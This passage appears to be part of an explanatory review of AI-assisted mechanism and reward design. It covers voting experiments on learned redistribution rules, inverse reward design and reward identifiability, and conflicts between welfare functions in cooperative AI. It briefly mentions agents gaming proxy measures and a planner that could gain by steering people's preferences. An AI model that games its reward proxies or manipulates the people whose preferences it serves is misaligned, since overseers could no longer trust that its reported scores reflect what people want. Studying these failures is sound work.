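The formula counts coins that players get back from the fund but not coins they keep. Someone who contributes 4 coins and gets 4 back is no richer than someone who keeps their 4 coins, yet the formula treats the first person as better served. Koster and colleagues chose the measure because it predicted votes well, and it does not necessarily reflect how well off the rule leaves people.

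The planner's objective was the sum of the four players' voting probabilities, averaged over simulated games. To choose the planner's opponent, the researchers first held a tournament among rules that mixed the three principles in different proportions. The pure liberal egalitarian rule won, so the planner trained against it. Training took 10,000 updates of 2,048 simulated votes each, about 20 million votes in all. The planner had no memory of earlier rounds, which kept its policy simple enough to draw as a chart.

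### What the planner learned, and how people voted

The learned rule paid players roughly in proportion to the share of their coins they contributed, as the liberal egalitarian rule does. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their own coins, which was about 2 coins for a player with 4 and about 5 for a player with 10.

New groups of four played ten practice rounds under equal sharing, then ten under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order. They then voted and played four more paid rounds. The chance that a rule was used in those rounds equalled its share of the four votes, so each vote moved the chance by 25 percentage points and nobody could gain by voting dishonestly.

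| Rival | Votes for the learned rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |

(These votes add up to 3,260, although the article puts the number of participants in this experiment at 2,508.)

The learned rule beat both equal sharing and the libertarian rule at every level of inequality. Equal sharing lets people live off others' contributions, so the fund shrinks and even the poorer players get less. The libertarian rule keeps the fund full but pays the poorer majority little. The learned rule gave the majority more than the libertarian rule did, while still making it costly to contribute nothing.

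Koster and colleagues also compared the learned rule with human referees. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In games where the poorer players received 4 coins, 62.4 per cent of 244 new players preferred the learned rule to the human referees. The referees responded less to what players contributed, and in particular gave too little to poorer players who contributed most of what they had.

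The result against the liberal egalitarian rule is less clear. Koster and colleagues also published the shares by level of inequality, with the shares that the simulated voters had predicted:

| Coins for each poorer player | Predicted share for the learned rule | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 (all equal) | 51.9% | 64.5% |

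The simulation predicted that the learned rule would win narrowly in every condition, but the real votes ranged from a loss to a large win. In the two most unequal conditions combined, the learned rule got 47.4 per cent of the vote, and Koster and colleagues find no reliable difference between the rules. The simulated voters were good enough to train a popular rule, but they predicted poorly how popular it would be in a particular group.

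When everyone starts with 10 coins, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, and a selfish player already earns the most by contributing everything, so it is surprising that the learned rule did so well there. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of machine learning for designing economic rules, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) suggest that the planner paid extra for contributions so that players would learn sooner that contributing is profitable. If so, the advantage could disappear once people know the game, and a vote after ten rounds would overstate how much they would like the rule in the long run.

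### When a majority needs its minority

Koster and colleagues trained a second planner on simulated players who adjusted their contributions to maximise their own return, instead of imitating people. Under unequal endowments, this planner paid out mostly to the three poorer players, as might be expected of a planner that counts votes, since they outnumber the one richer player. But 57.2 per cent of 736 new participants preferred the original rule, because under the second planner the richer player soon stopped contributing and everybody lost.

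The earlier example shows why. If all four contribute everything, the fund is 35.2 coins and equal shares are 8.8 each. Paying the richer player nothing would raise the others' shares to 11.7, but once the richer player stopped contributing, the fund would drop to 19.2 and the others would get only 6.4 each.

The richer player was therefore protected by being able to withhold money the majority wanted. If contributions were compulsory, the three poorer players would gain by voting for the rule that paid the richer player nothing. A minority with nothing to withhold would be just as unprotected.

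The method could also favour a different principle if the minority were poor. Suppose three players receive 10 coins each, one receives 4, and all contribute everything. The liberal egalitarian rule gives each of them 13.6 coins. The libertarian rule gives the three richer players 16 each and the poorer one 6.4, so three of the four players would gain by voting for it.

Koster and colleagues reply that this "tyranny of the majority" is less acute for the question they studied, because they chose endowments to match real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. In their summary for DeepMind, they add that weighing majorities against minorities needs more work. They also suggest adding protections to the planner's objective, much as laws protect minorities. That could work, but someone would have to decide whom to protect and how many votes the protection is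 worth, which would make part of the objective hand-set again.

### Self-interest or fairness?

People may vote for a rule because they think it is fair or because it pays them more. After voting, the players said which referee was fairer, which would make everyone better off and which would make them personally better off. All three answers predicted their votes, but personal gain was by far the strongest predictor. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested".

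The survey cannot separate the motives much further. A rule that takes people's means into account pays the poorer players more, and they may also sincerely think it fair, so self-interest and fairness would lead them to the same vote. Players also answered the survey after voting, so some may have been justifying their choice. The measure that best predicted votes is ambiguous too. A player might compare payouts with starting coins because 2 coins matter more to someone who has 4, or because they think a larger sacrifice deserves a larger return.

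If people voted before they knew whether they would be rich or poor, they would have less reason to favour either position. But they would have to imagine both instead of judging from experience.

### Starting without a rival rule

The original planner depended on two choices by the researchers, the formula for simulated votes and the rival it trained against. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed both. Its planner starts with a random rule. A group plays two games under this rule and votes for the game it preferred, so the games differ only in how people happened to behave. The researchers fit a network to the contributions and a separate model to the votes, and the planner trains against copies of itself to win more of the predicted votes. A new group then plays under the improved rule, and the process repeats.

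After seven repetitions with 1,656 people, the planner had produced a rule much like the earlier one, using 1,242 games instead of 4,809. The rule became steadily stricter over the repetitions. In games where the poorer players received 8 coins but contributed only 2, a richer player who contributed nothing got about 17 per cent of the fund under the fourth version and 6.1 per cent under the seventh.

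In a final test, the rule won 54.3 per cent of votes against the liberal egalitarian one, almost the same share as the original planner. The evidence is weaker, however, because the result (p < 0.06) falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p < 0.05).

Across the repetitions, models fitted to the early groups also predicted each later group less well, because people contributed and voted differently as the rule changed. This happened within a single game, so there is little reason to trust the same simulated voters in another game without new data.

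Collecting that data requires people to live under an unfinished rule in every repetition, and the first group lives under a random one. Balaguer and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limitation. This is harmless in a game with small payments, but nobody could set a country's taxes at random to see how people vote. They suggest restricting the possible rules beforehand, for example by starting from simulated data.

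### What the researchers still regard as unsolved

Tacchetti and colleagues describe the modelling problem as a paradox, because finding a good rule requires a good model of people, but fitting that model requires data from people who live under the rule. Collecting data repeatedly helps when behaviour changes gradually, but it may fail when behaviour jumps, as when a telephone suddenly becomes worth having because enough other people have one. Models that imitate past behaviour would miss such a jump. Models that infer what people want are also limited, because researchers rarely see what people do outside their usual habits.

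People may also behave strategically while the planner is learning. If a rich player knows the data will shape a future rule, they could contribute less now so that the planner learns to offer people like them more. Koster and colleagues prevented dishonest votes between two finished rules, but their method does not stop people from manipulating the training data.

Designers must also decide whose votes count and how to combine them. Koster and colleagues recruited online participants in Britain and the United States and weighted their votes equally. Tacchetti and colleagues mention carefully chosen stakeholders, other voting rules and randomly selected representatives as possible improvements. They also concede that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership by representatives.

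That concession partly answers an older objection by Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022). *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* criticizes researchers who call work on voting and social choice "democratic" with little regard for what the word means in politics and history. A commentary in Communications of the ACM applies the objection to Democratic AI by name. The objection is reasonable, because participants could not propose a rule, argue for it or ask for reasons, and the researchers chose the competing rules. It doesn't change the finding about which of two rules people preferred after trying both. Koster and colleagues say that they are offering a way to discover policies, and that elected representatives should decide whether to adopt them.

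### Voting on the objective

Zhang and colleagues, whose taxed apple-picking game appeared at the start, propose holding the vote earlier. In their framework, Social Environment Design, people vote on what the planner should maximise, and the planner then chooses the rule. The options could include the sum of everyone's payoffs, the smallest payoff or the Nash product.

Each round begins with the participants reporting their preferences, which a voting rule turns into an outcome function $w$. The planner then looks for the rules $\phi$ that give the highest score once people have responded to them with policies $\pi$:

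$$\max_{\phi}\; w(\phi, \pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\phi_0, \phi) \le \delta$$

The constraint keeps the planner's new rules within a distance $\delta$ of some initial rules $\phi_0$, as measured by $D$. The participants live under the new rules for a while and then vote again. Each round starts in the state where the last one ended, so a group that has stripped its orchard still has a bare orchard when it next votes.

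In the apple-picking example, the options form a continuous range:

$$w = \eta \sum_i u_i + (1-\eta)\,\min_i u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the number of apples agent $i$ collects. Each agent has a fixed selfishness between 0 and 1, which sets how heavily it weighs its own apples against those of neighbours it can see. The objective's weight $\eta$ is the average selfishness, so the planner gives more weight to the total when the group is more selfish. Of the four outcomes A to D, the function ranks C (18, 4, 1) first when $\eta$ is above one third and B (5, 5, 5) first when it is below. Zhang and colleagues draw selfishness evenly from the whole range, so the average will usually be near one half, which puts C first.

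The formula favours the total even more in larger groups, because the first term adds up everybody's apples while the second counts only one agent's. The participants determine $\eta$, but the designer decides much of what a given value means by choosing the formula.

Zhang and colleagues leave truthful reporting as an open problem, and in the example an agent can gain by misreporting. Suppose the three agents report their own selfishness, and the honest values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.4, the planner aims for C, and agent 3 gets 1 apple. If agent 3 reports 0 instead, the average falls to 0.3, the planner aims for B, and agent 3 gets 5 apples. Agent 1 could cancel this by reporting 1. As with the ratings earlier, using the median would remove the gain from exaggerating, but a median requires an order, and a longer ballot of unrelated objectives may have no natural one.

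Another problem is that people's preferences in the framework can change in response to what happens to them, which the planner's rules affect. A planner that optimized its scores in future rounds could benefit from making people want something easier to provide. Zhang and colleagues' planner optimizes only the current round's objective, which removes that incentive but also makes the planner short-sighted. If the group votes to maximize total apples, for example, the planner may leave too few for regrowth after the round ends. The researchers leave longer-term objectives for future work.

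They also argue that their approach could reduce the danger of majority tyranny, because people vote on objectives instead of specific rules and the approach does not have to use majority voting. Whether it reduces the danger depends on the ballot and the voting rule. A majority that expects to gain from maximizing the sum can still vote for that objective, even if it leaves one person with almost nothing. The framework also lets the planner's own preferences count in the vote, which could protect a minority or give the planner's owner more influence.

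### What a voter has to predict

Suppose the four outcomes are the only possible ones, and three agents choose by majority among the sum, the minimum and the product. They know that the planner will choose C under the sum, B under the minimum and D under the product. Agent 1 prefers the sum, agent 2 the product and agent 3 the minimum. The product beats each of the others by two votes to one, so the group gets D (7, 6, 4). If the agents had voted directly on the outcomes, A (8, 8, 2) would have beaten D by two votes to one. Voting on the objective could not produce A, because none of the three functions ranks it first.

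Those agents knew where each objective would lead. If agent 1 had voted for the minimum because it sounded like a guarantee, it would have supported its own worst outcome. To vote on an objective in their own interest, people have to predict which rule the planner will find, how everyone will respond and what they themselves will end up with. Someone who believes on principle that the worst-off should come first can vote for the minimum with less forecasting, but still can't know what the planner will sacrifice to raise it.

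People voting on a finished outcome don't need to forecast anything, because they can see what everyone received. But their vote settles only the outcomes on the ballot, so the designer must still infer what people would want in other cases. Voting on a rule falls between voting on an outcome and voting on an objective. Koster and colleagues' participants had played ten rounds under each rule, so they mainly had to judge whether the next few rounds would be similar. Without that trial, they would have had to predict how three strangers would respond to each rule. Koster and colleagues also note that people might have reacted differently if they had heard the rule explained instead of experiencing it.

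Learning enough to make such predictions takes effort, and large elections give people little reason to try. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025), a study of voting when information is costly, points out that majority rule rewards voters for learning only if their own vote decides the result, even though an informed vote can benefit everyone. With 1,000 other voters who are each equally likely to choose either option, the chance of a tie for one vote to break is about 2.5 per cent. If each of them has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the same option, it falls to about 1 in 6,000. In the investment game, by contrast, everyone learned about both rules by playing, and every vote changed the odds of a rule being chosen.

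## Using the same function in a different environment

People who rank outcomes or vote on rules judge what happens in one environment. Designers often want to use the resulting function in another, such as an orchard with more fruit, a larger group or a setting with agents that someone else trained. There, the same function can favour outcomes that the people who approved it would reject.

### When everyone has more

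Suppose a new orchard leads to the same four outcomes as before, except that every agent also receives 10 apples whatever it does.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 18, 12 | 48 | 12 | 3,888 |
| B | 15, 15, 15 | 45 | 15 | 3,375 |
| C | 28, 14, 11 | 53 | 11 | 4,312 |
| D | 17, 16, 14 | 47 | 14 | 3,808 |

The sum still selects C and the minimum still selects B, but the product now selects C instead of D, as it does whenever the extra amount exceeds 4 apples. Changing one agent's unit did not affect the product's selection, but adding a constant can, because the product depends on the proportions between payoffs, which the constant changes. Moving from D to C used to reduce agent 3's apples from 4 to 1, but now reduces them from 14 to 11.

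Whether C is a mistake depends on why the designer chose the product. If the designer meant it as a bargaining rule, the 10 apples should be subtracted, because the agents would have them without any agreement, and D then ranks first again. If the designer chose it because losing an apple hurts more when an agent has few, the 10 apples should be counted. Nobody in the new orchard is close to having nothing, so C may well be what the designer wants.

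Multiplying productivity by the normalised equality measure avoids this problem. For three agents, the product equals twice the smallest payoff plus the middle one, so the extra apples add 30 to every outcome's score and B still ranks first.

### When the group changes size

Suppose an orchard can give three agents 5 apples each or six agents 3 each. Feeding six agents gives a higher total, 18 against 15, but a lower average. When the number of agents is fixed, as in the original orchard, the total and the average always rank outcomes the same way, so no test there could have shown which one the designer meant.

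When the size of the group changes, the sum's ranking also depends on where zero is set. If an agent needs 4 apples to survive and the designer subtracts 4 from every payoff to count only the surplus, the three agents total 3 and the six total −6. The sum now favours the smaller group, whereas the same subtraction would never change the ranking for a group of fixed size.

The product's ranking of the two groups also depends on the units. It scores the three agents at 125 and the six at 729, but if the designer counts in tens of apples, the scores are 0.125 and about 0.0007. Taking the $n$-th root of the product for $n$ agents solves this, giving 5 and 3 apples. Equality measures also need their normalising factor, because without it their lowest possible value depends on the size of the group.

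Caftory and colleagues argue that hand-written rewards often fail to transfer because they rely on assumptions about a particular environment, population size or pattern of behaviour. They have tested their own method, MARP, in only one environment.

### When something new appears

A feature that is the same in every outcome can't affect how people rank those outcomes, so a designer has no obvious reason to include it in the formula. In an orchard where agents have no beam, counting apples may reproduce everyone's rankings. On a map with beams, the same formula doesn't account for time-outs, and a planner using it might encourage agents to knock one another out if this lets the apples regrow.

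A formula can also go wrong when all its terms can still be measured but no longer stand for the same thing. Shi and Knox's procedure allows speed and following distance to stand in for crash risk, but weights that suit dry roads will understate that risk on ice. They recommend using several different stand-ins when an agent can game them, so that the agent must behave roughly as intended to raise them all at once.

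Because the method uses questions about hypothetical trips, a designer can use it to learn how much a toll matters in a city that has none, as long as someone thinks to include tolls in the questions.

### Treating the written function as evidence

A designer who ranks the four original outcomes by the product of the agents' apples may care about how many apples each agent owns or how many each gains. These two functions agree in the original orchard, where every agent starts with nothing. If each agent instead starts with 10 apples, C has the highest product of apples owned, but D has the highest product of apples gained. The original rankings fit both functions, so a system that learns only from those rankings has no basis for preferring either.

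Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues gave an early formal answer to this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treat the function a designer writes as evidence about the one the designer intended, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a function that covers those. The robot later encounters lava. If it follows the function literally, it may drive straight through, because the function doesn't penalise lava.

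Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a run $\xi$, such as the number of grass and lava cells that the robot crosses. A function is a set of weights on these features. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ for those she intended and $\tilde M$ for the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a function if it leads to behaviour in training that scores well on the intended one:

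$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average list of features when the robot follows the written function in training, and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible intention:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

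$P(w^*)$ is how plausible the intention was beforehand. $Z(w^*)$ sums the exponential term over all the functions the designer could have written, so an intention isn't judged more likely just because it rates every possible behaviour highly.

Suppose the training map has a dirt route and a grass route, and the designer could write a function that sends the robot along either. She writes the one for dirt. With $\beta = 1$, a designer who values the dirt route 2 points more would write this function with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$, while one who values the grass route 2 points more would write it with probability 0.12. If both intentions were equally plausible beforehand, a preference for dirt is now about seven times as likely as a preference for grass. But lava never occurs on the training map, so a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it would be equally likely to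 write this function. The robot should therefore be as uncertain about lava as it was before.

Being uncertain isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Say that it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. A shortcut across one lava cell earns 6 points plus the lava weight, and a detour earns 3. On average the lava weight is zero, so the shortcut looks better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the run with the best worst case:

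$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

The robot computes the minimum over a sample of weights it considers plausible. The shortcut's worst case is −4 and the detour's is 3, so the robot takes the detour.

An action's worst-case score depends on what counts as zero, much as the Nash product depends on its benchmark. If the designer shifts the features so that they are all zero for one action, that action scores zero under every set of weights. Any other action then ranks below it unless it scores higher under all of them. The researchers tried several reference points, including the robot's starting state and its average features in training. The training average worked best, which they attribute to their training and test maps being similar.

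The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps added 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the inferred weights entered lava less often than those that took the written function literally. In another test, two sensors agreed throughout training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

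In the hardest tests, the robot had no direct indicator of lava, only 50 numbers for each cell. The method still helped. But every method had more trouble when a classifier trained on the known terrains first labelled each cell, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They did not test the method with human designers, whose mistakes may be more systematic than the formula assumes.

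They expected the most useful next step to be asking the designer further questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps their assumption about designers but does not require the intended function to have a particular form, as long as the system can start with a prior and update it. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate function for each of several environments, and the system treats them all as evidence about one intention. For example, if a designer writes a function that selects D in the original orchard and another that selects C in the richer one, the two functions are evidence that the designer intended the product of what agents own, because the sum would select C in both orchards and the product of gains would select D in both.

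### How much the data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* works out which rewards remain possible even with unlimited data. These rewards differ depending on whether the data are demonstrations or rankings.

Suppose an agent can plant a seed or rest. The intended reward is 4 if the seed grows, 0 if it doesn't, and 1 for resting. In the training orchard, half of all seeds grow, so planting is worth 2 on average and a good demonstrator plants. A mistaken function that gives 0 for a seed that grows, 4 for one that fails, and 1 for resting also makes planting worth 2 on average, so it explains the demonstrations just as well. In an orchard where 90 per cent of seeds grow, however, planting is worth 3.6 under the intended function and 0.4 under the mistaken one, so an agent trained on the mistaken function would rest when it should plant.

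The paper proves that there is no limit to how wrong this can go. Suppose the results of some actions have different probabilities in the new environment. Whatever average rewards we choose for all those actions there, some function gives exactly those averages and still explains the demonstrations in training. The proof requires that rewards can depend on what happens after an action. If they depend only on the situation and the action taken, the averages can no longer be chosen freely in this way.

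Rankings can do better, because an annotator sees whether the seed grew. If annotators choose with the noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, comparisons of fragments of runs determine the reward for every event that can happen in training. Those rewards still apply in an environment where the events have different probabilities, but the comparisons give no information about the rewards for events that were impossible in training.

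Even perfectly consistent rankings give only the order of outcomes. If outcome D ranks between B and C, we can't tell from the rankings whether getting D for certain is better than an even chance of B or C. That may not matter when each action has a known result, but it does when results depend on chance.

These results concern a single agent. In a group, new neighbours who dig up seeds change the odds of growth just as poor soil does, even if the map stays the same. The theorems also assume that people's judgements follow the learning method's model, so real rankings may leave more uncertainty about the value function than the theory predicts.

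Data from several environments can narrow the possibilities. If planting is worth 2 when half the seeds grow and 3.6 when nine tenths do, then the rewards $x$ for growth and $y$ for failure must satisfy

$$0.5x + 0.5y = 2 \qquad 0.9x + 0.1y = 3.6$$

The only solution is $x = 4$ and $y = 0$, the intended function.

### Carrying over only what the crowd shares

A designer may want to reuse only part of what people's rankings contain. For example, drivers have different destinations, but nearly all want to avoid crashes. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to transfer this kind of shared constraint to a new task whose reward doesn't include it.

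The obvious method is to fit one reward model to all users' comparisons and add its output to the reward for the new task. Lin and Brown prove that the fitted model will rank every safe run above every unsafe one if all users dislike unsafe actions strongly enough. But the model also learns where the users wanted to go. Because pooled comparisons amount to a Borda count, a large group of users who share a ranking can impose all of it. With four options, they are certain to do so if they supply more than three quarters of the comparisons.

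Lin and Brown therefore transfer skills to the new task instead of the fitted reward. Their algorithm receives comparisons in sets of 16, with each set coming from one user and without a label for that user's goal. A neural network infers a code for the goal from each set, and the algorithm trains a policy, or skill, for each code. In the new task, a second policy learns which skill to use at each step, using only that task's reward. If none of the skills ever takes an unsafe action, switching between them can't produce one.

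They tested this on six simulated control tasks. In one, the comparisons came from users who wanted to reach the four corners of a map while avoiding hazards, and the new tasks were to reach other points. The table gives averages over all six. A task score of 1 matches the performance of an algorithm that knows the safety rule, and a violation score of 1 matches the violations of an agent trained on the task reward alone. In the unequal data, one user supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others.

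| Method | Task, equal data | Violations, equal data | Task, unequal data | Violations, unequal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added rewards, averaged over ten weightings | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Skills trained on a fitted reward | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Skills trained directly on comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

Averaging over ten weightings makes the simpler method look worse than it would with a good weighting. In the main test, giving both rewards equal weight cut violations to 0.05, though the task score dropped to 0.82. In the task with hazards, equal weighting caused fewer violations than the skills trained on a fitted reward, 0.10 against 0.17. But the fitted-reward method is meant for designers who can't measure violations, and they have no reliable way to find a good weighting.

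Lin and Brown also ran a small test with language, in which an agent chose between two answers about pets. Their method never picked a harmful answer and scored 0.75 on the task, compared with 0.95 for an agent that ignored harm and picked a harmful answer 24 per cent of the time. A score of 0.75 is about the best a safe agent could achieve. Half of the pairs contained one harmful answer, and if the task favoured that answer half of the time, an agent that avoided harm would lose a quarter of the points.

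Programs simulating users made all the comparisons, with two to four different goals per task, and they agreed completely on what was unsafe. When Lin and Brown reversed some of the answers at random, violations increased. The proof doesn't fully cover the experiments. In a task where a ball has to roll at a set speed, the proof requires a penalty of more than 128 for an unsafe action, but the simulated users applied a penalty of 10 because larger ones interfered with training. The new tasks changed the goal but kept the same physical rules, so the results don't show what happens when a formerly safe action becomes dangerous.

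The method suits bans better than quotas. Suppose a tree can spare 5 apples a day, and one skill picks 5 in the morning while another picks 5 in the afternoon. Each is harmless alone, but an agent that switches from the first to the second at noon picks 10. Lin and Brown suggest making the agent keep each skill for longer, but this leaves it fewer ways to solve the new task. In a shared orchard, several agents could also each respect their own limit and still strip the tree together.

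### When two designers choose different functions

An agent's environment also changes when it meets agents that another designer trained. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study what happens when the designers have chosen different but reasonable welfare functions. In their simplest example, two agents choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

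| | Second agent: Bach | Second agent: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The sum is higher for Bach, at 5 points against 4, and the minimum is higher for Stravinsky, at 2 against 1. If the agents can toss a coin that both see, the Nash product is highest when they use it to choose the concert, because the expected payoffs are then 3 and 1.5 and their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. If the first agent's designer trains it for the sum and the second's trains it for the minimum, the agents go to different concerts and get nothing, which is the worst result under both functions.

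The problem arises only in games that are asymmetric between the players. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other, every function that is impartial between the agents would recommend a fair coin toss. Impartial functions can also all rule out a bad proposal, as none would choose payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two learning algorithms designed to encourage cooperation, then paired agents from separate training runs. In two standard social dilemmas, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, the pairs usually cooperated. In two bargaining games with unequal payoffs, pairs that had learned the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that had learned different ones did much worse. In a coin-collecting game, some agents punished a partner's attempt to share more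 equally as if it were cheating.

The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. An agent that notices its partner following a different function picks again at random from its own set, and punishes only behaviour that is inconsistent with every function in that set. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

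The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent that accepts both the sum and the minimum will end up following the minimum if its partner accepts nothing else. In the concert game, if both agents are flexible and settle on each concert equally often, they average 3 and 1.5 points, ignoring the rounds they lose while searching. The first designer could get 4 by insisting on the sum, and the second could get 2 by insisting on the minimum. If both insist, they get nothing. The designers therefore face much the same bargaining problem when they decide how flexible to make their agents.

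The experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs. If agents had to rely on their partners' reports instead, the partners could lie.

### Choosing among the remedies

A single general function is the easiest to check before anyone uses it. A designer can write down possible outcomes in the new environment, apply the function and see which one scores highest, as with the 10 extra apples. This works for changes the designer can foresee, such as a different group size or starting level, but not for those nobody has thought of, such as lava.

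A designer who writes a separate function for each situation doesn't have to find one formula that fits them all. CoVal, for example, uses separate criteria for each prompt. But the scores may not be comparable across situations. Suppose a designer uses the sum when the group harvests at least 20 apples, because fairness seems less urgent in good years, and the minimum otherwise. Of the four original outcomes, C then scores 23, B 5, D 4 and A 2. A planner that can influence the harvest will aim for C mainly because reaching 20 apples switches the score from the minimum to the sum, which is larger. The designer can avoid this by treating the separate functions as evidence about a single intention, provided that such an intention exists.

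Keeping several value functions protects against gaps in the data, but the usual cautious rule, which picks the outcome that scores highest in the worst case, favours some values over others. Suppose a planner is unsure whether to maximise the average payoff or the smallest one. The smallest payoff can never exceed the average, so it is always the worst case, and the planner will choose B exactly as if it were certain that only the worst-off agent mattered. If the planner instead measures how far each outcome falls short of the best available under each function, and minimises the largest shortfall, it will choose D. D's largest shortfall is 2, compared with 2.67 for B, 3 for A and 4 for C. However, this choice depends on which other outcomes are available.

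Asking people again is the only one of these remedies that can bring in a value nobody had expressed before, but it is slow, and people may have to experience the new environment before they can judge it. A robot at the edge of a lava field can't wait for a new survey, but it can take the detour while the designer decides how heavily to penalize crossing lava. Caution and further questions therefore work better together than separately, at least when avoiding the unfamiliar area sacrifices little.

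If there are several designers, each could consult its own users again and get the same answer as before, so their agents would still go to different concerts. The designers would need to agree on a function, or on a way to choose one, such as a coin toss, before the agents meet.
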